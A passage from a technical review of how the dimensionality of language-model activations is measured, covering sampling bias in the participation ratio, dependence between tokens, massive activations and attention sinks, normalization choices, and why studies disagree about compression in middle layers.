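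Oskin's remedy is to split the contexts into two separate halves and build the table twice. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two rows for token $t$, and $V$ is the number of tokens, the cross-covariance is

$$M = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)^\top.$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero and add no extra variance to the expected matrix. Oskin then averages $M$ with its transpose to get a symmetric matrix, and computes the PR from that matrix's eigenvalues.

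The correction changed every seed's PR by less than one unit. The five seeds that trained well had PRs of 98 to 107, averaged over the first five layers, and the three that trained badly had 30 to 46, so noise cannot explain the gap. The split does not correct the opposite bias, which comes from a limited number of rows, although Oskin says it does. The same tokens appear in both halves, so each one still forms a pair with itself.

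Chun and colleagues correct for both scarce inputs and noise. They present the same stimuli in two trials, take one factor of each product from each trial, and still combine only different rows. The method fails for noise that carries over from one trial to the next, such as slow drift in a recording. For that case they recommend running more trials and averaging over all pairs of trials, but this helps only if the noise becomes less correlated as the trials get further apart. Since scarce inputs lower the PR and noise raises it, correcting only one of the two can move an estimate further from the true value.

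### When tokens are not independent

Taking one token from each of 483 separate sentences is reasonably close to independent sampling. Many analyses instead use every token in a set of documents, so they have fewer independent samples than tokens. For example, 100,000 tokens may come from only 50 documents.

Tokens from the same document have a lot in common. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance, whereas 500 random directions would capture only 22% in a space of Gemma's width (2,304 units).

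Counting pairs again shows what this does to the PR. Suppose there are $D$ documents of equal length, and let $s$ be the average squared dot product between two different tokens of the same document, with all rows again of length 1. For long documents,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{s}{D}+\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the tokens were independent, $s$ would equal $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}$ and the formula would reduce to the original law. If all the tokens of a document were identical, $s$ would be 1 and only the number of documents would matter.

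Real text lies in between, and the document means give a lower limit for $s$. If differences between those means account for 30% of the variance, $s$ is at least 0.3² = 0.09. With a true PR of 500, the 100,000 tokens from 50 documents then give an estimated PR of at most about 265, the same as 565 independent tokens would give.

The row correction barely helps here because it removes only each token's pairing with itself, which contributes only 1/100,000, and keeps all the pairs of different tokens from the same document. It is better to pair only tokens from different documents, or to use one token per document.

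Lubana and colleagues take one token per text. They fix a position, such as the 200th token, collect the activation at that position from $M$ different texts, scale each to length 1, and compute

$$\frac{M^2-M}{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2-M}.$$

Subtracting $M$ removes the self-pairs from the numerator and the denominator. Lubana and colleagues call the result an intrinsic dimension, but it is an uncentred PR and therefore a linear measure. It rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. Because the measure is uncentred, it would also rise if the mean made up a smaller part of later activations, so the increase need not mean that later tokens vary in more directions. In either case, the last tokens of long prompts can give a different value from those of short prompts, even with unlimited data.

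Dependence between tokens also changes with depth. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the average dot product between standardized activations at two positions in a text changes with the distance between them. In all five language models they studied, the sum of this dot product over all distances increased roughly steadily from layer to layer. At long distances the dot product settled at a level above zero, because each text has its own mean activation, and this level was also higher in deeper layers. After they subtracted each text's mean, the correlation roughly levelled off in the second half of the network instead of continuing to grow.

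The same tokens can therefore amount to a smaller effective sample in a deep layer than in a shallow one. Suppose two layers both have a true PR of 500, and document means account for 10% of the variance in the earlier layer and 40% in the later one. With 100,000 tokens from 50 documents, the measured PR would be at most about 461 in the earlier layer and 193 in the later one. The network would seem to compress its representation by more than half, even though the true PR did not change. Cagnetta and Acevedo did not measure dimensionality, so their results suggest the direction of this bias but not its size.

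In the extreme case, where all the tokens come from a single prompt, adding more tokens from that prompt will not make their PR an estimate of the PR for text in general.

### Saturation curves

Many researchers use a saturation curve to check whether they have enough data. They compute the dimensionality on larger and larger subsets of the data, plot it against subset size, and look for a plateau. Chun and colleagues note that researchers usually judge the plateau by eye and sometimes extrapolate when there isn't one.

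A curve of measured PR against the number of inputs can look flat well before it reaches the true value. With a true PR of 500 and independent inputs, the measured PR is 417 at 2,500 inputs, 455 at 5,000 and 476 at 10,000. The last doubling adds less than 5%, which is easy to overlook on a plot that starts near zero.

When tokens are dependent, the estimate can plateau at the wrong value. In the example with 50 documents and $s = 0.09$, 10,000 tokens spread evenly over the documents give a PR of about 260, and 100,000 tokens give about 265. Ten times as many tokens change the estimate by only 2%, so the curve looks saturated at little more than half of the true value, and only adding documents would reveal the error.

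The law suggests that, for independent inputs, it is more informative to plot the reciprocal of the PR against the reciprocal of the number of inputs. If the law's assumptions hold, the points lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}$. A clear bend is a sign that the assumptions fail. When the data come from documents, the researcher should make the smaller samples by removing whole documents, because removing individual tokens leaves the number of documents unchanged.

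In brain recordings, *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) found that the exponent describing how fast the covariance eigenvalues fall off converged only with more than about 20 time samples per neuron. With fewer samples, the exponent was typically higher, which means a steeper spectrum. At 20 samples per unit, a layer of 4,096 units would need about 82,000 tokens. This is only a rough guide, because samples depend on one another differently in neural activity and in text, but the Llama 3 test used only 483 sentences, or about 0.12 samples per unit.

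Another check is to compare the directions found in two halves of the data. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) did this for gradients, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes, rather than for activations. With 200 text prefixes, the 128 leading directions were not stable across the halves. The number of directions needed for 95% of the variance was about 96, 100 and 107 for three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the paper presents these as descriptions of the samples, not as estimates for the population. With 200 rows, this count cannot exceed 190, so the three values may be similar partly because the samples were the same size.

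## Extreme tokens and the choice of normalization

A few tokens with very long activation vectors can determine the measured dimensionality of a whole layer. Most language models produce such tokens, usually at the start of a text. The same layer can have a PR near 1 or above 25, depending on whether a researcher keeps, drops or rescales these tokens.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as a single coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive values always lay in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full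 stop or line break. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, other punctuation and words such as "and" or "of" can have them too.

Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer and finds that their direction hardly changes afterwards. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), one feed-forward network produces them when a single coordinate of its input passes a certain value.

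Attention runs only backwards, so the first token can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) points out that attention therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to that token in every text. In LLaMA 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when they came first. Full stops and line breaks can develop them in the same way, because in many attention heads they attend mostly to themselves.

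Later tokens give much of their attention to these tokens, which researchers therefore call attention sinks. Sun and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-7B depends on its four massive values. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on the values being large, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

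### How a few tokens dominate the spectrum

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the tokens share one vector, far from all the others. Let $r$ be its distance from the mean of the ordinary tokens, in units of their own typical (root-mean-square) distance from that mean. If the ordinary tokens do not vary in the direction of this displacement, that direction's share of the total variance is

$$w = \frac{f r^2}{1 + f r^2}.$$

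A token's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the distance, so very few massive tokens can dominate it. If 1% of tokens are massive, they account for half of the variance at a distance of 10 and 90% at a distance of 30. Adding such tokens at a distance of 30 to a layer with the $1/i$ spectrum would lower its PR from 48 to 1.23 and its effective rank from 431 to about 2.5, even though the other 99% of the tokens would not change.

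Measured spectra look much like this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. In the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the centred activations. This makes any score weighted by variance misleading. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

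Delisle and Tan then recomputed the PCA without the first position of each passage. They used up to 128 passages of at most 128 tokens. The table's limits on the PR follow from the PC1 shares.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position dropped | PR, all tokens | PR, first position dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | at most 1.07 | at least 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start token | 96.59% | 2.85% | at most 1.07 | at least 35 |
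| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98.24% | 91.25% | at most 1.04 | at most 1.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | at most 1.17 | at most 1.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | at most 1.003 | at most 1.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with start token | 76.52% | 66.73% | at most 1.71 | at most 2.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 8.79% | 8.69% | at least 11.3 | at least 11.5 |

Removing at most 128 of GPT-2's 9,811 tokens (1.3%) raises its participation ratio at least 24-fold. The same removal has almost no effect on the participation ratio of Qwen-2.5-7B or Pythia-160M, which also have massive activations at later positions. In a separate count, tokens with unusually long vectors made up 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens (about one per passage) and 2.9% of Pythia-1.4B's (about two per passage).

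With Gemma-2-2B, dropping position zero seems not to have removed the start token. It lowered the PC1 share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, but dropping all special tokens as well lowered it to 14.9%. When passages could be up to 512 tokens long, dropping position zero had no effect. The software probably padded short passages on the left, so position zero held padding and the start token came later.

Massive activations can easily look like compression. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) pooled the tokens of 100 prompts and found that the PR fell to its lower limit in the middle layers of all eight models. They suggest that these layers distil the input into compact, abstract signals. But the models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, in which massive activations alone could push the PR to that limit. The paper's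 model rankings did not change when outlier coordinates were given less weight, but those rankings come from the last layer, where massive activations have usually shrunk. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that the middle-layer values are too close to the limit to distinguish the models.

### Start tokens and context length

Many language models expect a special start token before the text, and researchers can switch it off with one setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position leaves a PC1 share of 2.85% with a start token but 91.25% without one, so massive activations must also occur at later positions when the start token is missing. If two researchers both "excluded the first token", one could therefore report a PR above 35 and the other a PR below 1.2 for the same layer and text.

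The effect is reversed in Gemma-2-2B, where the start token causes most of PC1's dominance. Leaving it out lowers the PC1 share from 76.5% to 8.8%. No single rule about start tokens will make these two models comparable.

Context length matters because longer contexts have fewer massive tokens per ordinary token. Delisle and Tan ran 100,000 tokens through Pythia-160M and measured layer 6, varying only how they cut the text. PC1 held 87.6% of the variance with chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% with chunks of 512, and 33.0% when they joined texts into contexts of 2,049 tokens. These shares imply a PR between 1.14 and 1.30 for the 128-token chunks and between 3.0 and 9.2 for the 2,049-token contexts.

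The formula for $w$ predicts most of this change. If each chunk has a fixed number of massive tokens, quadrupling its length divides $f$ by four, and the ratio $w/(1-w)$ falls by the same factor. Starting from 87.6%, the predicted shares are 64% at 512 tokens and 31% at 2,049, close to the measured ones. Long documents could therefore appear to have more dimensions than short questions even if the ordinary tokens in both were equally spread out.

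The actual length of the texts matters, not the maximum allowed. In the test with separate passages, raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens lowered Pythia-160M's PC1 share only from 92.4% to 91.1%. Most passages were short, so their average length rose only from about 77 to 102 tokens.

### Whether the dominant direction is an artefact

Delisle and Tan tested whether the network uses PC1, the dominant direction, by setting every token's coefficient along it to the overall average while the model predicted text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 2.600 to 4.610, so the model typically gave the correct token about 7.5 times less probability. Doing the same to a random direction left the loss at 2.599, which shows that the model uses PC1 to predict text.

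They then replaced each coefficient with its average at that position in the text. Llama's loss stayed at 2.600, and GPT-2's was 3.933, compared with 3.929 before any edit. In both models, the value along this direction has to be roughly right at each position, but differences between texts at the same position hardly affect the loss. Almost all of the variance in Llama's layer therefore does little more than mark the first token.

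In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, deleting PC1 raised the loss from 2.578 to 8.443, and replacing the PC1 coefficient with its average at each position lowered the loss only to 4.437. This is consistent with the model having massive activations after the first position. If some of these fall on punctuation, for example, their positions vary between texts, and averaging would put a moderate value at many positions instead of a huge value at the right ones. The result shows that position alone does not determine the coefficient, but the coefficient could still carry very little information about the text.

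Other designs can avoid the long vectors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's vector in GPT-2 is about ten times as long as the others, but similar in length to them in versions of the model without layer normalization. Attention in those versions still seemed somewhat biased towards the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that two modified forms of attention kept a single coordinate from dominating the first token's vector.

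The clearest example is DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches. PC1 held 96.2% of the variance of its patch activations. Delisle and Tan used an existing method to redirect the output of 50 neurons into an extra token, without retraining the model. PC1's share among the patches fell to 4.0%, which raised the PR from at most 1.09 to at least 25. This change is unlikely to have made the network's representation of images 20 times richer.

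### Centring and standardizing

Centring subtracts the same vector from every activation, so it preserves the differences between them and leaves massive activations in place. All the PC1 shares above come from centred data. The mean may also be far from any typical token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the PC1 share and the 1.9% of tokens with long vectors imply that $r$ is roughly 200, so these few tokens would pull the mean about four typical distances away from the centre of the ordinary tokens.

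Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) provided the historical case for it by examining cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, in four models with 768 coordinates each. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed with one coordinate removed explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones.

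Timkey and van Schijndel used the name "rogue dimensions" for these coordinates, which have means far from zero and unusually high variance. When they set individual coordinates to zero, they found that the ones that dominated similarity scores had no matching influence on the model's predictions. After they standardized the coordinates, similarity scores agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and later layers no longer seemed to represent words badly.

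A rogue or outlier dimension is a coordinate that is extreme for many tokens, while a massive activation is a single extreme value at a particular token. Sun and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions to find ten in LLaMA2-7B, and none of them was one of the two dimensions with massive activations.

Standardizing can suppress both, but it also loses information. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at 1% of tokens and otherwise varies by about 0.3. Its standard deviation is about 259, so standardizing shrinks its ordinary variation to about 0.001, which is effectively lost. Standardizing preserves the correlations between coordinates but removes the differences in their variances, so coordinates that barely vary get the same weight as all the others.

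The result also depends on the axes. If the massive direction lies along one or two coordinates, standardizing reduces it to a tiny share of the total variance. If it were spread evenly over all coordinates and they all had the same variance, standardizing would leave the PC1 share unchanged. Rotating the axes does not change the PR of the original covariance matrix, because the eigenvalues stay the same.

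Later work also challenged the idea that outlier dimensions matter little. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five binary language classification tasks. They then tried to do each task by applying a threshold to the single coordinate with the highest variance. In GPT-2 this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. It worked much less well in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). These results do not show that the original models stored task knowledge in that coordinate, because a binary answer needs only one number and fine-tuning may have put it there.

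*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by testing models without extra training. In the last layer of each of eight models, between 4 and 38 coordinates had extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Setting these coordinates to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, whereas zeroing equally many random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates favoured common words such as "the". In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, zeroing them made almost no difference. Each model therefore has to be tested to see whether standardizing suppresses something it relies on.

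### Scaling to unit length and whitening

Scaling each vector to length 1 keeps its direction and discards its length, so a massive token counts no more than any other. It also restores the equal row lengths that the law for sampling bias assumes. Delisle and Tan compared reconstruction errors for a published GPT-2 autoencoder whose inputs are scaled this way. When an autoencoder reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w)$ times the overall unexplained fraction, where $w$ is PC1's share of the variance. This ratio was 10.9 for the original activations and 1.03 for the scaled ones, which implies that scaling reduced PC1's share from about 91% to about 3%.

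The order of centring and scaling affects the result. Suppose 1% of tokens are massive and lie 200 times as far from the origin as the ordinary tokens, which vary around it. Scaling first and then centring gives the massive direction about 1% of the variance. With centring first, the massive tokens have moved the mean by two typical distances, so subtracting it shifts all the ordinary tokens in the same direction. After scaling and a second centring, the massive direction has about 15% of the variance. A similar effect may explain why scaling centred vectors worked badly for Qwen-2.5-7B in Delisle and Tan's tests, where the autoencoder's error outside PC1 rose from 32% to 47%. For GPT-2, the error hardly changed.

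Whitening rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. All the variances become 1, so the PR equals the number of components, whatever the variances were before. It preserves which combinations of coordinates vary at all, but removes the differences in variance that a linear dimensionality is meant to summarize.

Researchers often add a small constant $\epsilon$ to each eigenvalue before dividing, to avoid magnifying tiny components. The PR then depends on $\epsilon$. For the $1/i$ spectrum, the PR is about 4,056 when $\epsilon$ is a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue and about 1,434 when $\epsilon$ is a hundredth. Whitening can still be useful for other purposes. With the smaller constant, it lowered the autoencoder's error outside PC1 by 39% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but the total error more than doubled.

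### Dropping tokens or removing PC1

Dropping extreme tokens preserves the exact geometry of the rest, in the original units, but the result then describes only ordinary tokens. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) often omits position zero because a few long vectors would otherwise hide all other structure in a PCA plot. It studied GPT-2 and a LLaMA model, but omitting position zero would fail for Qwen-2.5-7B.

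A cutoff on vector length removes extreme tokens wherever they occur. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result, because no vectors had lengths between 5 and 20 times the median.

The choice of cutoff begins to matter later in the network. In layer 30, a cutoff of 10 times the median lowers the PC1 share from 75.0% to 8.0%, but a cutoff of 20 times removes almost no tokens and leaves the share at 74.9%. A researcher who used the higher cutoff throughout would find a PR of at least 34 in layer 7 and at most 1.8 in layer 30, and could mistake the difference for a collapse late in the network. Reporting how many tokens the rule removed from each layer would help readers avoid this mistake.

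Removing PC1 keeps every token but deletes one coordinate from each. This preserves everything perpendicular to PC1, including whatever else the massive tokens contain, but loses any information that ordinary tokens carry along PC1. For many purposes the loss seems small. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on four text-classification tasks, using averaged activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 86.41% with the full activations, 86.40% without PC1 and 38.38% with PC1 alone. PC1 mattered more for other properties, such as a token's position. Without PC1, a linear predictor of position explained 74% of the variance instead of 95%.

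Removing PC1 can raise the PR even when PC1 is not an outlier. The $1/i$ spectrum has no massive activations, yet removing its first component raises the PR from 48 to 97. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a few tokens cause PC1's dominance, such as the effect of dropping those tokens.

### Measuring after the model's own normalization

Most transformers rescale each vector before attention, before the feed-forward network and after the last layer. Layer normalization, the version in GPT-2 and Pythia, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A clear reason to measure the normalized vector is that the next part of the network receives it as input.

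Pythia-160M shows how much the point of measurement can matter. Delisle and Tan computed PC1's share at every stage on the same 65,705 tokens, numbering the layers from 0.

| Stage | PC1 share | Limits on the PR |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | at least 19.9 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.8–22.6 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 1.7–2.8 |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 1.07–1.15 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 1.6–2.4 |
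| After final normalization | 6.0% | at least 16.7 |

In three untrained copies of the model, PC1 never held more than about 5% of the variance, so the dominant direction develops during training. In the trained model, PC1 still holds most of the variance at the end of the last layer. The final normalization then cuts its share more than tenfold and raises the PR at least sevenfold, with no attention or feed-forward computation in between.

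This treatment preserves what the next part of the network can use and removes most of the information in a vector's length. It also applies the learned weights, which can enlarge some coordinates and shrink others. Attention and the feed-forward network usually have separate normalizations with different weights, so one layer can have several normalized versions of its vectors, with different dimensionalities. None of these is the dimensionality of the residual stream itself, which still contains the long vectors.

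## Why comparisons between layers disagree

Researchers often plot dimensionality against depth to see where a network compresses or expands its representation. For language models, these plots can have opposite shapes. Skean and colleagues found that entropy drops in the middle layers, and they interpret the drop as compression. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers and associates the peak with abstract processing of language.

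In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the entropy drop in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-6.9B. Cheng and colleagues found the peak in the same two models, so differences between the models cannot explain the disagreement. The studies differ in which activations they collected, how they measured them, and whether they included the first token of each text.

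### The choice of point cloud

Skean and colleagues measured what they call prompt entropy, using an activation matrix whose rows are all the tokens of one prompt. Cheng and colleagues cut text into sequences of 20 tokens and built one matrix from the last tokens of 10,000 sequences. Only the matrix of a whole prompt includes the first token, which has a massive activation in the middle layers of most language models.

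The choice of point cloud alone does not explain the disagreement. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured all the tokens of one prompt, as Skean and colleagues did, but used the same estimator as Cheng and colleagues, GRIDE. It infers the intrinsic dimension from ratios of distances to near neighbours. They again found a peak, in the early to middle layers.

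Linear measures do not always produce a dip either. The corrected PR that Chun and colleagues computed on last tokens in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) computed three measures on the same last-token representations and correlated each measure's layer profile with how well the layers predicted human brain activity. In three OPT models, all three correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.90 for GRIDE and 0.86 for the number of components holding 99% of the variance, but −0.05 for the PR, so the PR profile must have had a different shape from the other two. Some of the last tokens may have had massive activations, which can occur at later positions in Pythia models.

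| Study | Point cloud | Measure | First token | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Uncentred entropy | No exclusion stated | Dip |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Uncentred entropy | Included | Dip |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 1,024 tokens of one prompt | GRIDE | Included | Peak, early to middle |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 sequences | GRIDE | Absent | Peak |
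| Cheng and Antonello | Last tokens of 10,000 sequences | GRIDE, PCA at 99%, PR | Absent | Peak for GRIDE; PR differs in Pythia-6.9B |
| Chun and colleagues | Last tokens of 483 sentences | Corrected PR | Absent | Peak |

The clear dips come from studies that applied a measure based on the eigenvalues to a cloud containing the first token.

### How one token produces the entropy valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive first token must lower the entropy. Let $x_0$ be the vector of the first token, $M = |x_0|^2$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. The square of the largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest value that $\sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$ can take for any direction $v$ of length 1. Any particular direction therefore gives a lower bound, and the proof uses the direction of the first token. Along it, the first token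 contributes $M$ and every other token contributes $|x_i|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its angle to the first token. This gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} |x_i|^2 \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if all the other tokens are perpendicular to the first one and 1 if they are all parallel to it. The squared singular values sum to $M + R$, so the leading direction holds at least a share

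$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}.$$

A corollary limits the entropy. For a given leading share, the entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other $r - 1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. Hence

$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1),$$

provided that $p$ is at least $1/r$. As the first token grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the limit on the entropy approaches zero.

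Suppose a prompt has 512 tokens, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. If the other 511 vectors each have a squared length of 1, the first has a squared length of 10,000, which is 10,000/10,511, or 95.1%, of the total. Even if $\alpha$ is zero, the uncentred PR is then at most $1/0.951^2 \approx 1.10$. The entropy is at most 0.50, so the effective rank is at most 1.64. If the other 511 vectors were all perpendicular to one another, removing the first token's row from the matrix would raise the PR to 511.

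Centring would barely change this result if the ordinary tokens vary around the origin.

For a measure they call dataset entropy, Skean and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each prompt into one row. This averaging does not stop the first token from dominating either. If the other 511 tokens are perpendicular to it and to one another, the first token still accounts for 95% of the average's squared length. Centring does help here, though, because the first token's vector is nearly the same in every prompt. For prompts of equal length, it shifts all the averages by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the overall mean removes that shift.

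The first token barely affects a nearest-neighbour estimator. In the 512-token example, this massive token contributes only one of the 512 distance ratios, and it is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token. With TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, including it raises the estimate by about 0.2%. This explains how entropy can fall almost to zero in the same kind of cloud where the intrinsic dimension peaks.

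Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound on the entropy nearly equaled the measured value in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, averaged over 100 texts. They also ran six models on about 7,500 mathematics problems and found that changes in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

The same arithmetic can produce the rise in entropy near the output. In the last layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow, and the ratio of the first token's length to theirs drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10. In a 512-token prompt, this change alone raises the upper limit on the PR from about 1.001 to more than 37. The representation can therefore appear to expand even if the ordinary tokens vary in the same directions as before. Gemma 7B has a similar profile, but its first token has a long vector from the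 start, and the vectors of the other tokens shrink before the middle layers and grow again later.

Several of Skean and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured entropy at separate points within each layer and found a marked drop only after the residual connections, where the network adds each new output to a running total called the residual stream. The outputs showed only mild compression before they were added. A massive activation would cause this pattern, because a few layers add it to the residual stream and it stays there through the later layers. Replacing tokens with random ones also raised the entropy mainly in the early layers of Pythia-410M. Skean and colleagues infer that deeper layers are more robust to noise, but an entropy dominated by the first token would also change little when other tokens were replaced.

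The paper attributes the valley in entropy to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the previous ones. BERT, which uses context on both sides of a token, kept a high entropy throughout. Mamba is also autoregressive, but it uses a recurrent state instead of attention, and its profile was much flatter than Pythia's. The training objective alone therefore cannot account for the valley.

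The entropy also depends on the tokens after the first. When Skean and colleagues made prompts more repetitive, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The bound is consistent with this, since its last term depends on how the remaining tokens spread over the other directions. Models can also have several massive tokens, and the effective rank may then be close to the number of distinct massive directions rather than close to one.

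### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause the valley by editing Llama 3 8B so that the feed-forward network in its first layer added nothing to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 in the layers where it normally drops to 0.02. Before the edit, 85–100% of the attention heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. After the edit, none did.

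The size of the recovery depends on the units of the entropy, which the paper labels as normalized in its figures but gives in bits in its text. If the values are fractions of the maximum for a 512-token prompt, the edit raised the effective rank from about 1.1 to between 12 and 23. If they are bits, the effective rank rose only from 1.01 to about 1.4, and the tokens would still lie almost entirely along one direction.

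Some models needed more than one edit. Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in stages. Removing the feed-forward contribution at one stage restored only part of the entropy, while removing it at every stage eliminated the compression.

These edits are good evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy. They do not show how spread out the ordinary tokens were in the original model, because the edits changed the inputs to every later layer. A more direct check would leave the model unchanged and drop the first row before measuring each layer. Delisle and Tan did this for a middle layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and PC1's share of the variance fell from about 97% to 3%. Repeating the measurement at every depth would show whether any valley remains among the ordinary tokens.

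The conclusions of other papers also need this check. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a normalized entropy near zero in the middle layers of a standard transformer and concludes that the token representations have collapsed into very few dimensions. A modified transformer with narrower middle layers kept a higher entropy. One massive token could explain the low value in the standard model, and the modified design may only have kept that token from growing so large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* says that massive activations collapse representations into a low-dimensional subspace, but its evidence of near-constant directions concerns the first token.

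If one token largely determines the entropy, there is little reason to expect the layer with the lowest entropy to be the most useful, and the evidence is mixed. Skean and colleagues tested each layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an entropy valley, but the model separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

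### The peak in intrinsic dimension

In 2019, before large language models became common, Ansuini and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension across the layers of image networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes their profile as a "hunchback" that is highest in the early to middle layers. The rise is surprising because a smooth map cannot increase the true dimension of a manifold.

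Valeriani and colleagues (2023) extended this work to transformers for images and proteins, and ran a preliminary test on one language model. They found an early peak, then a valley, and sometimes a second peak. According to Cheng and colleagues, Valeriani's team averaged the tokens of each sequence and found the most meaningful representations in the valley, whereas Cheng's team found them at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the different point clouds may partly explain this disagreement.

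Cheng and colleagues studied five language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. All have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so width cannot explain differences between them. From each of three collections of text (novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture called the Pile), the team drew 50,000 sequences and divided them into five sets of 10,000. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in every model. Its main peak typically began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension rose again near the output in all five models, and in OLMo it rose as high as the main peak.

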